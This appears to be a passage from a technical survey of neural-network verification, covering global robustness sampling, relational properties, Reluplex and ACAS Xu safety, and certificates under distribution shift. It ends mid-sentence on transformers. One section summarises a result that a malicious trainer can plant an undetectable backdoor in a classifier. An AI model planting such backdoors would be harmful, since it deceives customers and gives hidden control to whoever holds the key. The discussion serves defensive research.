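Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, replace "every confident input" with "nearly every confident input" so that they can use samples. They draw inputs from a distribution D and record two numbers for each: the network's confidence, here between 0 and 1, and the distance to the nearest change of class, as estimated by a local robustness checker. These numbers make each input a point in a plane. For a chosen confidence κ and radius ρ, the violations are the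 points with confidence at least κ and distance below ρ, which occupy a corner-shaped region.

A theorem from learning theory gives a sample size at which, with high probability, every such region with a probability of at least η contains a sampled point. If a region contains none, its probability must be below η. Suppose also that at least a share p of all inputs has confidence κ or more. Then

Pr(distance < ρ, given confidence ≥ κ) < η/p.

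With η = 0.0001 and p = 0.01, fewer than 1% of the inputs at that confidence have a change of class within ρ. Establishing this with 99% confidence in the whole procedure takes 989,534 samples, which cover all pairs of κ and ρ at once. For one pair chosen in advance, a Clopper–Pearson bound would need only about 46,000 samples to show that the region's probability is below 0.0001. The number of samples does not depend on the size of the images or the network, because the plane always has two dimensions.

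This method never abstains, but its guarantee becomes weak or disappears for some inputs. At low confidence, the sample usually includes inputs close to a boundary, so the guaranteed radius is near zero. Roughly the most confident 1% of inputs have no conditional guarantee of their own, because the sample contains too few of them. Up to 1% of the inputs above a given κ may also violate the stated radius.

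The result also depends on the quality of the robustness checker. For handwritten digits, Blohm and colleagues mostly used a program that proves a robustness radius, with 31,635 samples and a bound of 5%. For CIFAR-10, they used an attack, so those results bound only how often that attack succeeds, and adversarial examples may exist more often. Measurements on separate test images agreed with the guarantees in 211 of 230 runs. The samples were validation images with added random noise rather than new draws from the true distribution, which may explain some of the 19 exceptions.

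Blohm and colleagues also calculate that if the samples come from a slightly different distribution, the bound η/p becomes (η + Λ)/(p − Λ), where Λ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of inputs. With the values above, a Λ of only 0.001 raises the bound from 1% to 12%, and there is no bound when Λ is 0.01.

### Properties that compare two runs

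A single run cannot violate global robustness, because a counterexample consists of two inputs and their outputs. Computer scientists call such properties hyperproperties, or relational properties. Monotonicity is another such property. For example, if a loan applicant's income rises and everything else stays the same, the score must not fall. A simple fairness property requires that changing only a sensitive attribute, such as sex, never changes the decision. Boetius and Leue warn that a developer can satisfy this property just by withholding the attribute from the network, which does not make the decisions fair in practice.

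Such specifications are easy to get wrong. Boetius and Leue's formula for monotonicity requires one input to rise but omits the condition that the others stay fixed. A network could satisfy the formula as printed only if it ignored all the other inputs.

An ordinary verifier can check a relational property if the user builds a larger network around the original. For global robustness, the first part takes an input x and a shift of at most ε, and outputs both x and the shifted input. Two copies of the original network then process one input each. The last part combines their outputs into a single number that is non-negative exactly when the property holds. Each part needs only additions and ReLUs. For example, the larger of a and b equals b + ReLU(a − b). The verifier then has to prove that this number never falls below zero. A fairness property with five values of the sensitive attribute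 needs five copies of the original network.

Using two copies of the network doubles the number of ReLUs, which squares the number of possible sign patterns. The inputs also range over the whole domain instead of a small ball, so few neurons keep the same sign throughout. Katz, Barrett and colleagues tried this encoding in *Reluplex* (2017) with the first verifier that could handle ACAS Xu, but succeeded only on small networks.

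Bounding the copies separately also discards the fact that their inputs are close. Suppose x and x′ lie between −1 and 1 and differ by at most 0.1. Interval arithmetic gives a range of 0 to 1 for both ReLU(x) and ReLU(x′), so it can only show that they differ by at most 1. The true limit is 0.1, because a ReLU never enlarges a difference. RaVeN, a method from 2024, therefore bounds the difference at each neuron as well as the two values.

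*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds branch and bound to RaVeN. The resulting program, SABRE, splits a problem according to which copy of the network has the larger input at a chosen neuron. If the first copy's input x exceeds the second's input x′ by Δ, the first copy's ReLU output exceeds the second's by between 0 and Δ. The table shows how many global robustness problems RaVeN and SABRE each solved, with time limits from seven minutes to two hours.

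| Networks | Neurons | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 47% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 54% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 32% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 21% |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 36% |

Together they solved 319 of the 817 problems, or 39%. The usual method of splitting on individual neurons added 93 problems to RaVeN's total, while SABRE added 204, although neuron splitting did better on CIFAR-10. The image results are less than fully global because, for MNIST and CIFAR-10, both inputs of a pair must lie within 2/256 to 12/256 of a single image, so the domain is a small norm ball. Only the ACAS Xu problems use the operating ranges of a real application. Fukuda and colleagues therefore make progress on comparing two runs, but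 they do not show how to verify a property for all photographs.

### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu

The designers of ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft, calculated the best advice for a large grid of encounters with another aircraft, the intruder, and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes. This was a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes.

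The advice depends on seven quantities: the distance ρ to the intruder, the angle θ at which it appears, its heading ψ relative to the aircraft's own, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft are no longer vertically separated, and the previous advice. The time takes one of nine fixed values and the previous advice one of five, and each of the 45 combinations has its own network. Each network scores five options, and the system advises the one with the lowest score: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

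One property requires a turn when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. With distances in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians, its precondition is

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, own speed ≥ 980, intruder speed ≥ 960,

and its postcondition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. (A relative heading of π, about 3.14, means that the aircraft fly in exactly opposite directions.) Every part of the everyday description has become a limit on an input or a comparison of outputs.

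Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' verifier, searches for a counterexample. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for systems of linear constraints. It temporarily allows a ReLU's output not to match its input, fixes these mismatches one at a time, and treats positive and negative inputs to the ReLU as separate cases only when repeated fixes fail. The table shows results for seven of the ten properties. Reluplex also proved the other three, which concern one network each.

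| Situation and required output | Networks proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant and much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores below a set limit | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| Intruder directly ahead, two versions: "clear of conflict" never wins | 42 for each version | 0 | 0 |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right turn | 1 | 0 | 0 |
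| Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left turn: "clear of conflict" or weak left | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The 35 violations reflected an error in the specification, not a fault in the networks. The developers had given the networks a strong preference for repeating earlier advice and, on reflection, considered the behaviour acceptable. The violation in the last row was a real discrepancy from the original table, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining. Katz and colleagues used ordinary floating-point arithmetic for speed and acknowledge that, because of rounding, their proofs are not a full guarantee.

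### From the network to the aircraft

The head-on property covers about one part in 40 million of the networks' input range, and it has almost no effect on whether the aircraft collide. The closing speed is at least about 1,940 feet per second, so a gap of 1,800 feet disappears in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves an aircraft sideways by little more than 20 feet. Whether the aircraft pass safely depends on the advice the networks gave earlier, for other inputs, and on how the aircraft responded to it.

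Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop, in which a network gives advice, the aircraft move for a second, and their new positions become the next inputs. This requires a formal description of how the aircraft move (a world model). They generously assumed that the sensors are perfect, that the aircraft follows advice at once and exactly, and that the intruder flies straight at constant speed. They checked once per second for unsafe states, defined as those in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart.

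Bak and Tran's method rounds positions, speeds and angles to a grid, so a network can receive only finitely many inputs and the verifier can run it on each relevant one. The verifier then works backwards from the unsafe states. For each group of these states, it calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and keeps only the positions at which the network would have given the advice that leads to the collision. It repeats this step until no positions remain, which proves that the aircraft cannot reach that group, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system starts to operate. In the second case, it has found a complete path from a normal starting position to a near collision. Bak and Tran then replay this path without rounding, and make the grid finer if the collision does not occur.

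They tried to prove safety for all permitted speeds by dividing the unsafe states into 1,267,200 groups. Within about a minute, the program found near collisions that also occurred with the original networks. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the networks turned it back in front of the intruder. Another took 159 seconds to unfold. A few seconds before the collision, the advice switched from weak left to strong right, just as the angle θ jumped from −π to π. Both values describe the same direction, directly behind the aircraft, but they are at opposite ends of a network's input range.

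Bak and Tran proved the system safe when they restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. This took 32 minutes and required checking 3.7 million cases. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, a near collision was possible. The proof applies to the system that rounds its inputs, so a manufacturer relying on it would have to install the rounding step in the aircraft too.

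Simulation could easily have missed these failures. Earlier developers had evaluated the system with 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran a hundred batches of that size for each of two types of encounter, under their own assumptions. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch contained about 17 near collisions on average. When their altitudes converged during the encounter, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none.

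All these results concern an early prototype, not a system in service. But Reluplex proved its properties on that prototype's networks, so a complete system can fail even when properties of its networks have been proved.

### Why there is no formula for a pedestrian

"Directly ahead" becomes −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 because θ is one of the network's inputs. For a network that controls a car's brakes using camera images, the corresponding property is "if a pedestrian is in the way, stop". The postcondition is easy to write as a minimum braking force. The precondition, however, would have to be a formula over perhaps a million pixel values that is true of exactly those images in which a pedestrian is in the way, in any clothing or light and even when partly hidden. Nobody has such a formula, which would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector and make training one unnecessary.

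Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen face a milder version of this problem. They would like to search only meaningful images, but these generally have no formal description, so their search also includes noise.

Robustness and relational properties avoid the problem of defining the right answer because they either take it from a labelled example or only compare two outputs. They therefore can't rule out the most important failure, since a network that never brakes is perfectly robust, monotone and fair.

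A developer could use a second network as the precondition and prove that the car brakes whenever a pedestrian detector raises an alarm. That proof doesn't cover pedestrians the detector misses. Boetius and Leue also use networks to describe sets of inputs, but they construct those networks by hand to match the intended set exactly, which nobody can do for pedestrians. Alternatively, the developer can separate perception from control and prove a property of the controller alone, such as "brake if the reported distance is below 20 metres". The controller's inputs then have physical meanings, as in ACAS Xu, but the accuracy of the reported distance still has to be checked by testing. There is no formula for harmful text either, so work on language models relies on an oracle to judge sampled outputs.

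### Behaviour that tests cannot reveal

Tests support conclusions about untested inputs only if we assume something about how the network was made. In 2022, for example, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest company training a classifier for a customer can plant a backdoor in it. Anyone with the backdoor's secret key can then change an input slightly to get a different output of their choice, and the customer has no practical way to distinguish the classifier from one trained honestly.

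The result assumes that the trainer is malicious, and it does not imply that ordinary training creates such backdoors. It also assumes that the customer can submit inputs and observe outputs but has only a realistic amount of computing time. Secure digital signatures must also exist, which most of internet security already relies on. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for some simple kinds of network, the backdoor stays hidden even from a customer who inspects all the weights and the training data, provided that certain mathematical problems from cryptography are hard to solve.

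A bound on the failure rate can be correct for such a classifier. Inputs that trigger the backdoor almost never arise by chance, so they add almost nothing to the rate, but someone with the key can produce one whenever they like. A sound verifier gives better protection, because it cannot prove robustness at an input where a change within the stated radius triggers the backdoor. But it may time out without finding the backdoor, and verifiers also time out on many networks that have none.

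## Guarantees when the data distribution changes

Even without a backdoor, a classifier that passes its tests can fail in use because its inputs come from a different distribution. A developer who measured 95% accuracy on one distribution wants to know how low accuracy can fall on another. The methods below differ in how they measure the shift and what the user must know about it.

### From a radius to an accuracy

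Certified radii can guarantee accuracy under shifts that move each input only slightly. Suppose a classifier has a certified accuracy of 70% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and a shift, whether from sensor noise or an attacker, moves every input by less than 0.5 without changing its correct label. Every input that the classifier got right with a certificate keeps both its prediction and its label, so accuracy after the shift is at least 70%. The 70% is subject to sampling error, and if it was measured on 500 test images, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound at 95% confidence is about 66%.

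Few real shifts have a limit that every input obeys, but an average may be available. Let δ be the average distance that inputs move. Markov's inequality states that at most a share δ/r of the inputs can move by r or more, because a larger share would by itself push the average above δ. After the shift, the classifier can err only on inputs that moved this far and on those that had no certificate for a correct prediction. It follows that

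accuracy after the shift ≥ certified accuracy at r − δ/r.

With r = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, at most 10% of the inputs move by 0.5 or more, so accuracy is still at least 60%. No better bound follows from these numbers alone, because the shift might move exactly 10% of the inputs, all of them certified, just far enough to change their predictions.

The inequality holds for every r, and the best choice of r increases with the size of the shift. If a shift moves inputs by 0.3 on average, the ImageNet classifiers of Carlini and colleagues, with a certified accuracy of 71.1% at radius 0.5, are guaranteed an accuracy of only 11.1% after the shift. The guarantee is 24.3% using the certified accuracy of 54.3% at radius 1.0, and 14.5% using the 29.5% at radius 2.0.

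These are small movements. By comparison, brightening every pixel of a CIFAR-10 photograph by a tenth of the range from black to white moves it by an ℓ2 distance of 5.5. The argument also treats each new input as a moved version of an old one, which fits the change caused by a dirty camera lens better than the change caused by using the camera in a new city.

### Rotation, brightness and blur

Many everyday image changes are large in pixel distance but have only one or two parameters, such as an angle or a change in brightness, and they can greatly reduce accuracy. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) cites an ImageNet classifier whose accuracy fell from 74.4% to 21.8% under random brightness changes of up to 40%. A certificate for such a change puts the parameter in the precondition, for example "the image is this photograph, rotated by any angle between −5° and 5°". The share of test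 images with both a correct prediction and such a certificate is then a lower bound on accuracy under any shift that rotates images within that range.

A verifier cannot test every rotation angle because there are infinitely many. DeepG, which Mislav Balunović and colleagues published in 2019, instead bounds each pixel's value between two straight lines as the image rotates. To find the lower line, it calculates the pixel's value at a sample of angles and uses linear programming to fit a line below those values. The curve of pixel values could still dip below this line between samples, but a Lipschitz bound limits how far. For example, if the gap between the curve and the line changes by at most 0.5 per degree and the samples are 0.1° apart, every angle is within 0.05° of a sample, so the curve can dip at most 0.025 below the line. Lowering the line by that amount makes it valid at every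 angle. DeepG finds the upper line the same way. A verifier based on linear relaxation then starts from these lines instead of a norm ball. Because all the lines depend on the same angle, the verifier also accounts for how the pixels change together.

Franco, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*, applied DeepG to small networks for traffic signs, with rotations from ±0.1° to ±5°. They found scaling and shearing harder to certify than rotation, and the long computation limited how many ranges they could try. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) presents a newer method that tightens the enclosure with bounds made of several straight pieces, which follow the curve more closely. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*,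 present Super-DeepG, a tool from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. It improves the linear bounds and the Lipschitz step, and runs on graphics processors. They report that it is more precise and faster than earlier tools.

TSS adapts randomised smoothing to the same problem by randomising the parameter of the change. For brightness, the smoothed classifier labels many copies of the image, each brightened or darkened by a random amount from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and takes a vote. An attacker who brightens the image by b moves the centre of that distribution by b. The half-space argument for Gaussian smoothing therefore applies along a single line, and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) is a change in brightness. With σ = 0.3 and 99% of the votes, the radius is 0.70, more than two-thirds of the range from black to white. The guarantee doesn't shrink with the number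 of pixels, because it needs no conversion between norms.

This works only if two changes in a row equal one change of the same kind, a property that Li, Rimanic and colleagues call resolvable. Changes in brightness have it as long as the program does not cut off values at black or white. Gaussian blur has it too, because the variances of successive blurs add up. Blur cannot be negative, and the researchers found that noise from an exponential distribution gives better certificates than Gaussian noise. If the random variance has mean m, the worst-case argument allows an attacker to add up to

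m · ln(1 / (2(1 − p_A)))

to the variance, which is 3.9m when the winning class has 99% of the votes.

Rotation is not resolvable. Each time an image is turned, its pixels must be interpolated, so turning by 10° and then by 5° gives a slightly different picture from turning by 15°. TSS therefore samples many angles and calculates an upper bound on the ℓ2 distance between the image at any other angle and the nearest sampled image. If smoothing certifies every sampled image to at least that distance, the guarantee covers the whole range of angles. For rotations within ±30°, TSS achieved 30.4% certified accuracy on ImageNet.

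Both methods prove guarantees for a formula that models the change, so the user has to trust that the formula describes the real change. When a camera tilts by 5°, the picture turns, but new background also appears in the corners and the lighting may change. DeepG also relies on correct Lipschitz bounds, and TSS certificates have a small chance of error from sampling.

### Changes that only examples can describe

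No simple formula describes how fog or wear on a road sign changes an image, so *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) uses a generative model instead. The generator takes an ordinary image and a short list of numbers, called the latent code, and outputs an altered image. It learns from pairs of ordinary and altered images. The specification requires the classifier to correctly label every image that the generator can produce from a given image using a latent code inside a specified ball.

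Joining the generator to the classifier gives one larger network whose input is the code, so a standard verifier can in principle check it. Generators often contain sigmoids, smooth S-shaped functions that, unlike ReLUs, stay curved however often the verifier splits them. The problems that verifiers have been tried on are small. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes one such benchmark, which joins an MNIST classifier to a generator trained to shear digits. Shearing already has an exact formula, so the benchmark tests the verifiers, not whether a generator can capture a shift such as fog.

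Here the user has to trust the generator. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates a theorem about a common type of generator, the conditional variational autoencoder. If its training loss is small enough, then with high probability, for a real pair of ordinary and altered images, some code of length at most α produces an image within distance β of the real altered one. Both α and β depend on the loss.

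A proof about the generator's outputs therefore does not by itself cover the real image, which may be up to β away from the nearest output. The classifier must also be robust to a further change of size β, and even then the theorem allows rare exceptions. The theorem applies only to the kind of shift in the training pairs, so a generator trained on light fog gives no assurance about dense fog. The generator may also produce an image in which nobody could recognise the object, and the specification would still require the original label.

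### When some inputs become more common

Some shifts change how often each kind of input occurs without changing the inputs themselves. The total variation distance, written Λ in the previous section, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. A classifier error is one such event, so the shift can raise the error rate by at most this distance. For example, a classifier with 95% accuracy will still have at least 85% accuracy after a shift with a total variation distance of 0.1.

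Suppose the share of a clinic's patients with influenza rises from 10% to 20%, while the symptoms of patients with and without influenza stay the same. The total variation distance between the old and new distributions is 0.1. If the classifier's error rate was 5%, the worst case is that all its errors were on influenza patients. It then misdiagnoses half of them, and its error rate doubles to 10%. The bound of 15% is higher because it covers every shift of this size, including one that replaces a tenth of the patients, all correctly diagnosed, with patients the classifier misdiagnoses.

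Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, obtain a tighter bound here by using the Hellinger distance H, defined by

H² = ½ Σ (√P(z) − √Q(z))²,

where the sum runs over all pairs z of an input and a label. Their proof treats distributions as arrows. Give every z its own axis and let the arrow for P have the coordinate √P(z) on that axis. The squares of the coordinates add up to 1, so every distribution has an arrow of length 1, and the angle between the arrows for P and Q is arccos(1 − H²). The error rate e is the sum of the squares on the axes where the classifier errs, which means that √e is the sine of the angle between the arrow and the space of correct answers. Turning the arrow adds at most the angle of the turn, so

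error after the shift ≤ sin²(arcsin √e + arccos(1 − H²)),

as long as the two angles add up to at most 90°. (Weber and colleagues print this in a longer but equivalent form.) In the clinic, H is about 0.10, and the bound on the error rate is 12.9% instead of 15%.

The method needs only the network's error rate on a sample from P, not access to its weights, so Weber and colleagues could apply it to a full-size ImageNet classifier, where they claim the first useful guarantee of this kind. They also tested it on coloured digits. In the training data, 0 to 4 were green and 5 to 9 were red, and a classifier learned to separate the two groups perfectly, mostly by colour. The researchers then mixed in digits with the colours swapped. If 10% of the digits have swapped colours and the classifier gets all of those wrong, its error rate is 10%, which equals the bound apart from sampling error. Total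 variation would give the same figure. The experiment shows that the worst case can happen, but the researchers knew the distance only because they had made the mixture.

### When the inputs themselves move

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, object that total variation and similar measures reach their maximum when two distributions have no inputs in common, even if every input has barely changed. A new camera that adds a faint tint to every picture could have this effect, and the bounds above would then guarantee nothing. The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem. It is the smallest average distance between paired inputs, over all ways of pairing old inputs with new ones. If paired inputs must also share a label, it is the δ of the opening argument for the most favourable pairing.

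Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, bound the average loss under every shift whose Wasserstein distance is at most ρ. Imagine that an attacker may move each input anywhere but must pay a price γ per unit of cost. The attacker's best result at x is

φ(x) = the maximum over x′ of [loss at x′ − γ · cost of moving x to x′].

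By this definition, the loss at any new position is at most φ(x) plus γ times the cost of getting there. Averaging over all inputs gives

average loss after the shift ≤ average of φ + γρ.

Every nonnegative Lagrange multiplier gives a valid upper bound on the worst-case expected loss. The duality theorem that Sinha and colleagues use shows that, for continuous losses, the tightest of these bounds equals that loss.

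Subtracting δ/r from the certified accuracy is a special case of this formula, in which an error counts as a loss of 1 and the attacker incurs a penalty of 1/r per unit of distance. The attacker then gains nothing by moving a correctly classified input with a certified radius of r, and at most 1 from any other input. With 70% certified accuracy at r = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the bound on the error rate is 30% + 10%, as before. The formula can also give partial credit for inputs with smaller certified radii. If two-thirds of the uncertified 30% are correct predictions with a certified radius of 0.25, causing an error on one of them incurs a penalty of at least 0.5. These inputs therefore count as half an error each, and the guaranteed accuracy rises from 60% to 70%.

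Finding the maximum in φ is hard for a deep network, and NP-hard if the network uses ReLUs. Sinha and colleagues therefore use smooth activation functions and penalize the squared distance. If the weight on this penalty is large enough relative to the curvature of the loss, the expression in brackets has a single peak, which gradient ascent can find. A large weight corresponds to a small shift, so the method can only guarantee robustness to small or moderate shifts.

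In an experiment on handwritten digits, their certificate stayed above the worst-case loss on the test images. However, the plotted curve left out the theorem's allowance for finite samples, and the single-peak condition held for only 98% of the training images. The researchers warn that the full bounds may be too large for security-critical use. Weber and colleagues later compared the two approaches on artificial data and found that this bound quickly became useless as the shift grew.

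Kumar and colleagues avoid the condition on curvature by adding noise. Their classifier makes one random change to each input and labels the result. If an input moves by a distance d, its probability of getting the right label changes by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of noisy copies before and after the move. For Gaussian noise, this is 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1. This function is concave in d, so its average over all inputs is at most its value at the average distance δ. With σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, accuracy falls by at most 4 percentage points. The starting accuracy is that of a single noisy copy, which may be lower than that of a majority vote over many copies, but each prediction runs the network only once.

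The noise can also act on colour. Kumar and colleagues rotated the hue of each CIFAR-10 photograph by a random angle from the full colour circle. A photograph and a hue-shifted version of it then produce the same distribution of copies, so a hue shift of any size does not lower accuracy, which they certified at 87.9%. For changes in the balance of red, green and blue, they showed the network only one colour channel, chosen at random, and certified an accuracy of 87.1%.

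Such a classifier cannot use the information it randomises, which could cause serious errors on traffic signs, where red and blue mean different things. The guarantee also covers only shifts that rotate every hue in an image by the same angle, so it does not cover the effect of evening light. Kumar and colleagues list weather, facial expressions and user preferences as changes that still need a suitable measure of distance.

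### Using unlabelled inputs from the new distribution

All these bounds cover the worst case over many possible shifts. A user who already has inputs from the new distribution, even without labels, may be able to get a tighter bound.

Conformal prediction outputs a set of classes that contains the true class with a stated probability. It uses labelled examples that were not used in training, and gives each a score that is high when the model assigns the true class a low probability. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, the set for a new input contains every class whose score is no higher than the 90th smallest example score. If the new input comes from the same distribution as the examples, the score of its true class is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the set contains the true class at least 90% of the time. This holds for any model, although a bad model produces large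 sets.

In 2019, Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues extended the method to covariate shift by weighting each example by how common such an input is under the new distribution relative to the old one. Suppose 10 of 100 examples are night-time images, but half the images in use will be. Each night-time example gets a weight of 5 and each daytime example a weight of 5/9. To set the threshold, the method sorts the examples by score, places the new input's weight above them all, and takes the first score at which the running total reaches 90% of all the weight. By a common rule of thumb, the 100 weighted examples are worth only 36 unweighted ones, because the ten night-time images carry half the weight.

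The 90% is an average over all inputs, so 98% coverage by day and 82% by night would satisfy it. The guarantee also holds only if the weights are correct. They are easy to calculate when the only change is the share of night-time images, but for photographs in general somebody has to estimate them, and an error can invalidate the guarantee. Inputs of a kind that never occurred under the old distribution have no finite weight.

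An algorithm can also refuse to give a guarantee when the new inputs look too different. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, study learners that receive labelled training examples and unlabelled new inputs, and then either output a predictor h or reject. The outputs are numbers, and the error is the root of the mean squared difference from the label. If the learner accepts, then with high probability

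error of h on the new data ≤ opt + λ + ε.

Here opt is the lowest error that any network of the chosen type can reach on the training distribution, λ is the lowest sum of errors on the old and new data that a single such network can reach, and ε is a small allowance. A learner that always rejected would satisfy this condition, so the definition also requires the learner to accept with high probability when the old and new inputs have the same distribution.

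The learner decides by computing a list of features for every input and comparing the average products of pairs of features on the old and new inputs. Let f be the network that achieves λ. If h and f differ by a weighted sum of these features, their mean squared difference depends only on those averages. When the averages nearly match, h and f are therefore about as close on the new inputs as on the old ones, where they differ by at most the sum of their errors. Adding the error of f on the new data shows that the error of h there is at most about λ plus the training error of h, which is close to opt.

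Chandrasekaran and colleagues make no assumption about the new inputs, but they restrict the training distribution, for example to a bounded region. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoids, but for deeper networks the proved running times can grow exponentially with the accuracy required. The algorithm trains its own predictor by a form of polynomial regression, so it can't certify an existing network.

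### Who supplies the size of the shift

A learner can't detect a change in the labelling rule from unlabelled inputs alone. Suppose all labels are 1 or −1, the learner has found a perfect predictor, and then every label flips while the inputs stay the same. The new inputs look exactly like the old ones, so the learner has to accept, and its predictor now has an error of 2. The theorem still holds because λ is also 2, since no predictor can be close to both a label and its opposite. But calculating λ requires labels from the new distribution, which the learner doesn't have. Other procedures that look only at inputs have the same problem, because they give the same result whether or not the labels have flipped. For example, a bank that moves its "high income" classifier to another country can't tell from a list of incomes what people there consider high.

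Even without such a change, measuring the shift is hard. Weber and colleagues prove theorems that need an upper limit on the Hellinger distance, but they describe estimating this distance from data as largely an open problem. Two samples of photographs normally have no image in common, so comparing them directly would put the distance at its maximum of 1 even if both came from the same camera. A program that learns to tell old images from new ones can establish a lower limit on the distance, but not the proven upper limit that a guarantee needs.

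Knowledge of the situation can sometimes provide a limit on the size of the shift. A clinic can count its influenza patients, and an engineer who photographs the same scenes with an old and a new camera can measure how much each picture changes. For an attacker, the limit is an assumption about what the attacker can change.

If a model makes no errors on 300 freshly labelled inputs from the new distribution, the Clopper–Pearson bound of about 1% on its error rate applies whatever the shift was, so no limit on the shift is needed. Bounds over sets of distributions are useful before the new data exist. A developer can also read them as operating conditions, such as "accuracy stays above 85% as long as the mix of patients changes by no more than a tenth".

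### Certified models on natural shifts

There is only thin, mixed evidence that training for small worst-case changes also helps with changes that the certificates don't cover. In 2021, Jiachen Sun and colleagues reported that smoothed classifiers with ℓ2 certificates were vulnerable to corruptions that alter an image gradually across its whole area, such as those caused by weather. Li, Rimanic and colleagues reported that classifiers trained for TSS certificates held up much better than ordinary ones on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, two collections of blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded photographs. But those classifiers had already been trained on changes such as blur and brightness, so the result is not evidence that ℓp certification transfers to other kinds of change.

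Franco and colleagues made a more recent comparison, using adversarial rather than certified training. They trained two copies of a small convolutional network on ten classes of German traffic signs, one normally and one against attacks with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01. They then altered 4,800 test images at random and calculated certified radii with GPUPoly, the linear-relaxation verifier mentioned earlier. The last two columns give estimates of how often a correctly classified image has a larger certified radius than a misclassified one; chance would be 50%.

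| Change to the test images | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training | Radius favours correct image, ordinary | Radius favours correct image, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 90.8% | 85.7% | 87.7% |
| Blur | 91.7% | 85.7% | 79.7% | 82.4% |
| Rotation within ±30° | 63.8% | 71.9% | 69.0% | 77.2% |
| Scaling by 0.1 to 1 | 38.6% | 38.6% | 50.9% | 54.4% |

Adversarial training improved results by eight points under rotation, worsened them by six under blur and made no difference under scaling. Each figure comes from a single network, so a different seed might change it. Still, these results don't suggest that robustness in a norm ball carries over to natural shifts in general.

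The last two columns matter for anyone who uses the radius as a sign that a prediction is correct. This works well on unaltered images, where Franco and colleagues report that requiring a modest radius removed about 75% of the misclassified images and only 11% of the correctly classified ones. Under strong scaling, where most predictions were wrong, the radius was barely better than chance at distinguishing correct predictions from incorrect ones.

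### Large radii far from the data

A large certified radius does not mean that an input resembles the training data either. The small ReLU network from the earlier sections assigns the same class to every input above 1.2, so its certified radius is 8.8 at x = 10 and 998.8 at x = 1,000, even though the training data may contain no input above 3.

Franco and colleagues prove that this is typical of ReLU networks. Multiplying almost any input by a growing factor eventually brings it into a region where no ReLU switches on or off, so the scores are linear functions of the input. The margin then grows in proportion to the factor while the slopes stay the same, so the radius, which is the margin divided by a slope, also grows. The proof requires that no two classes have the same weights in that region and that the certified ball stays inside it. When the researchers scaled up one input step by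 step, its certified radius grew in proportion.

Franco and colleagues acknowledge that pixel values between 0 and 1 leave little room to move far away, so the theorem does not settle what happens with real images. They therefore compared certified radii on familiar and unfamiliar images. For a convolutional network trained on MNIST, digits had larger radii than letters, Japanese characters or clothes in 78% to 87% of comparisons. For adversarially trained traffic-sign networks, traffic signs had larger radii than ordinary photographs or house numbers in 55% to 70% of comparisons.

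One traffic-sign network reversed the order, with CIFAR-10 photographs having larger certified radii than traffic signs in about 81% of comparisons. It had been trained with outlier exposure, which teaches a network not to be confident on unrelated photographs. This may have made its scores nearly flat on such pictures, giving them a large radius because the radius is the margin divided by the slope, and the slope was even smaller than the margin.

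Franco and colleagues recommend combining certificates with a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs. On the network trained with outlier exposure, four standard detectors ranked traffic signs as more familiar than the other pictures in at least 97% of comparisons. On a version trained against adversarial attacks, without the unrelated photographs, they did so in 54% to 89% of comparisons.

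## Applying robustness certificates to transformers and prompts

Language models are transformers, and researchers developed most of the bounds described so far for simpler networks. A transformer divides its input into tokens, which in text are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers). In its characteristic operation, attention, each token collects information from the others. An attention head multiplies every token's vector by three trained matrices to get a query, a key and a value. For token i, it then computes

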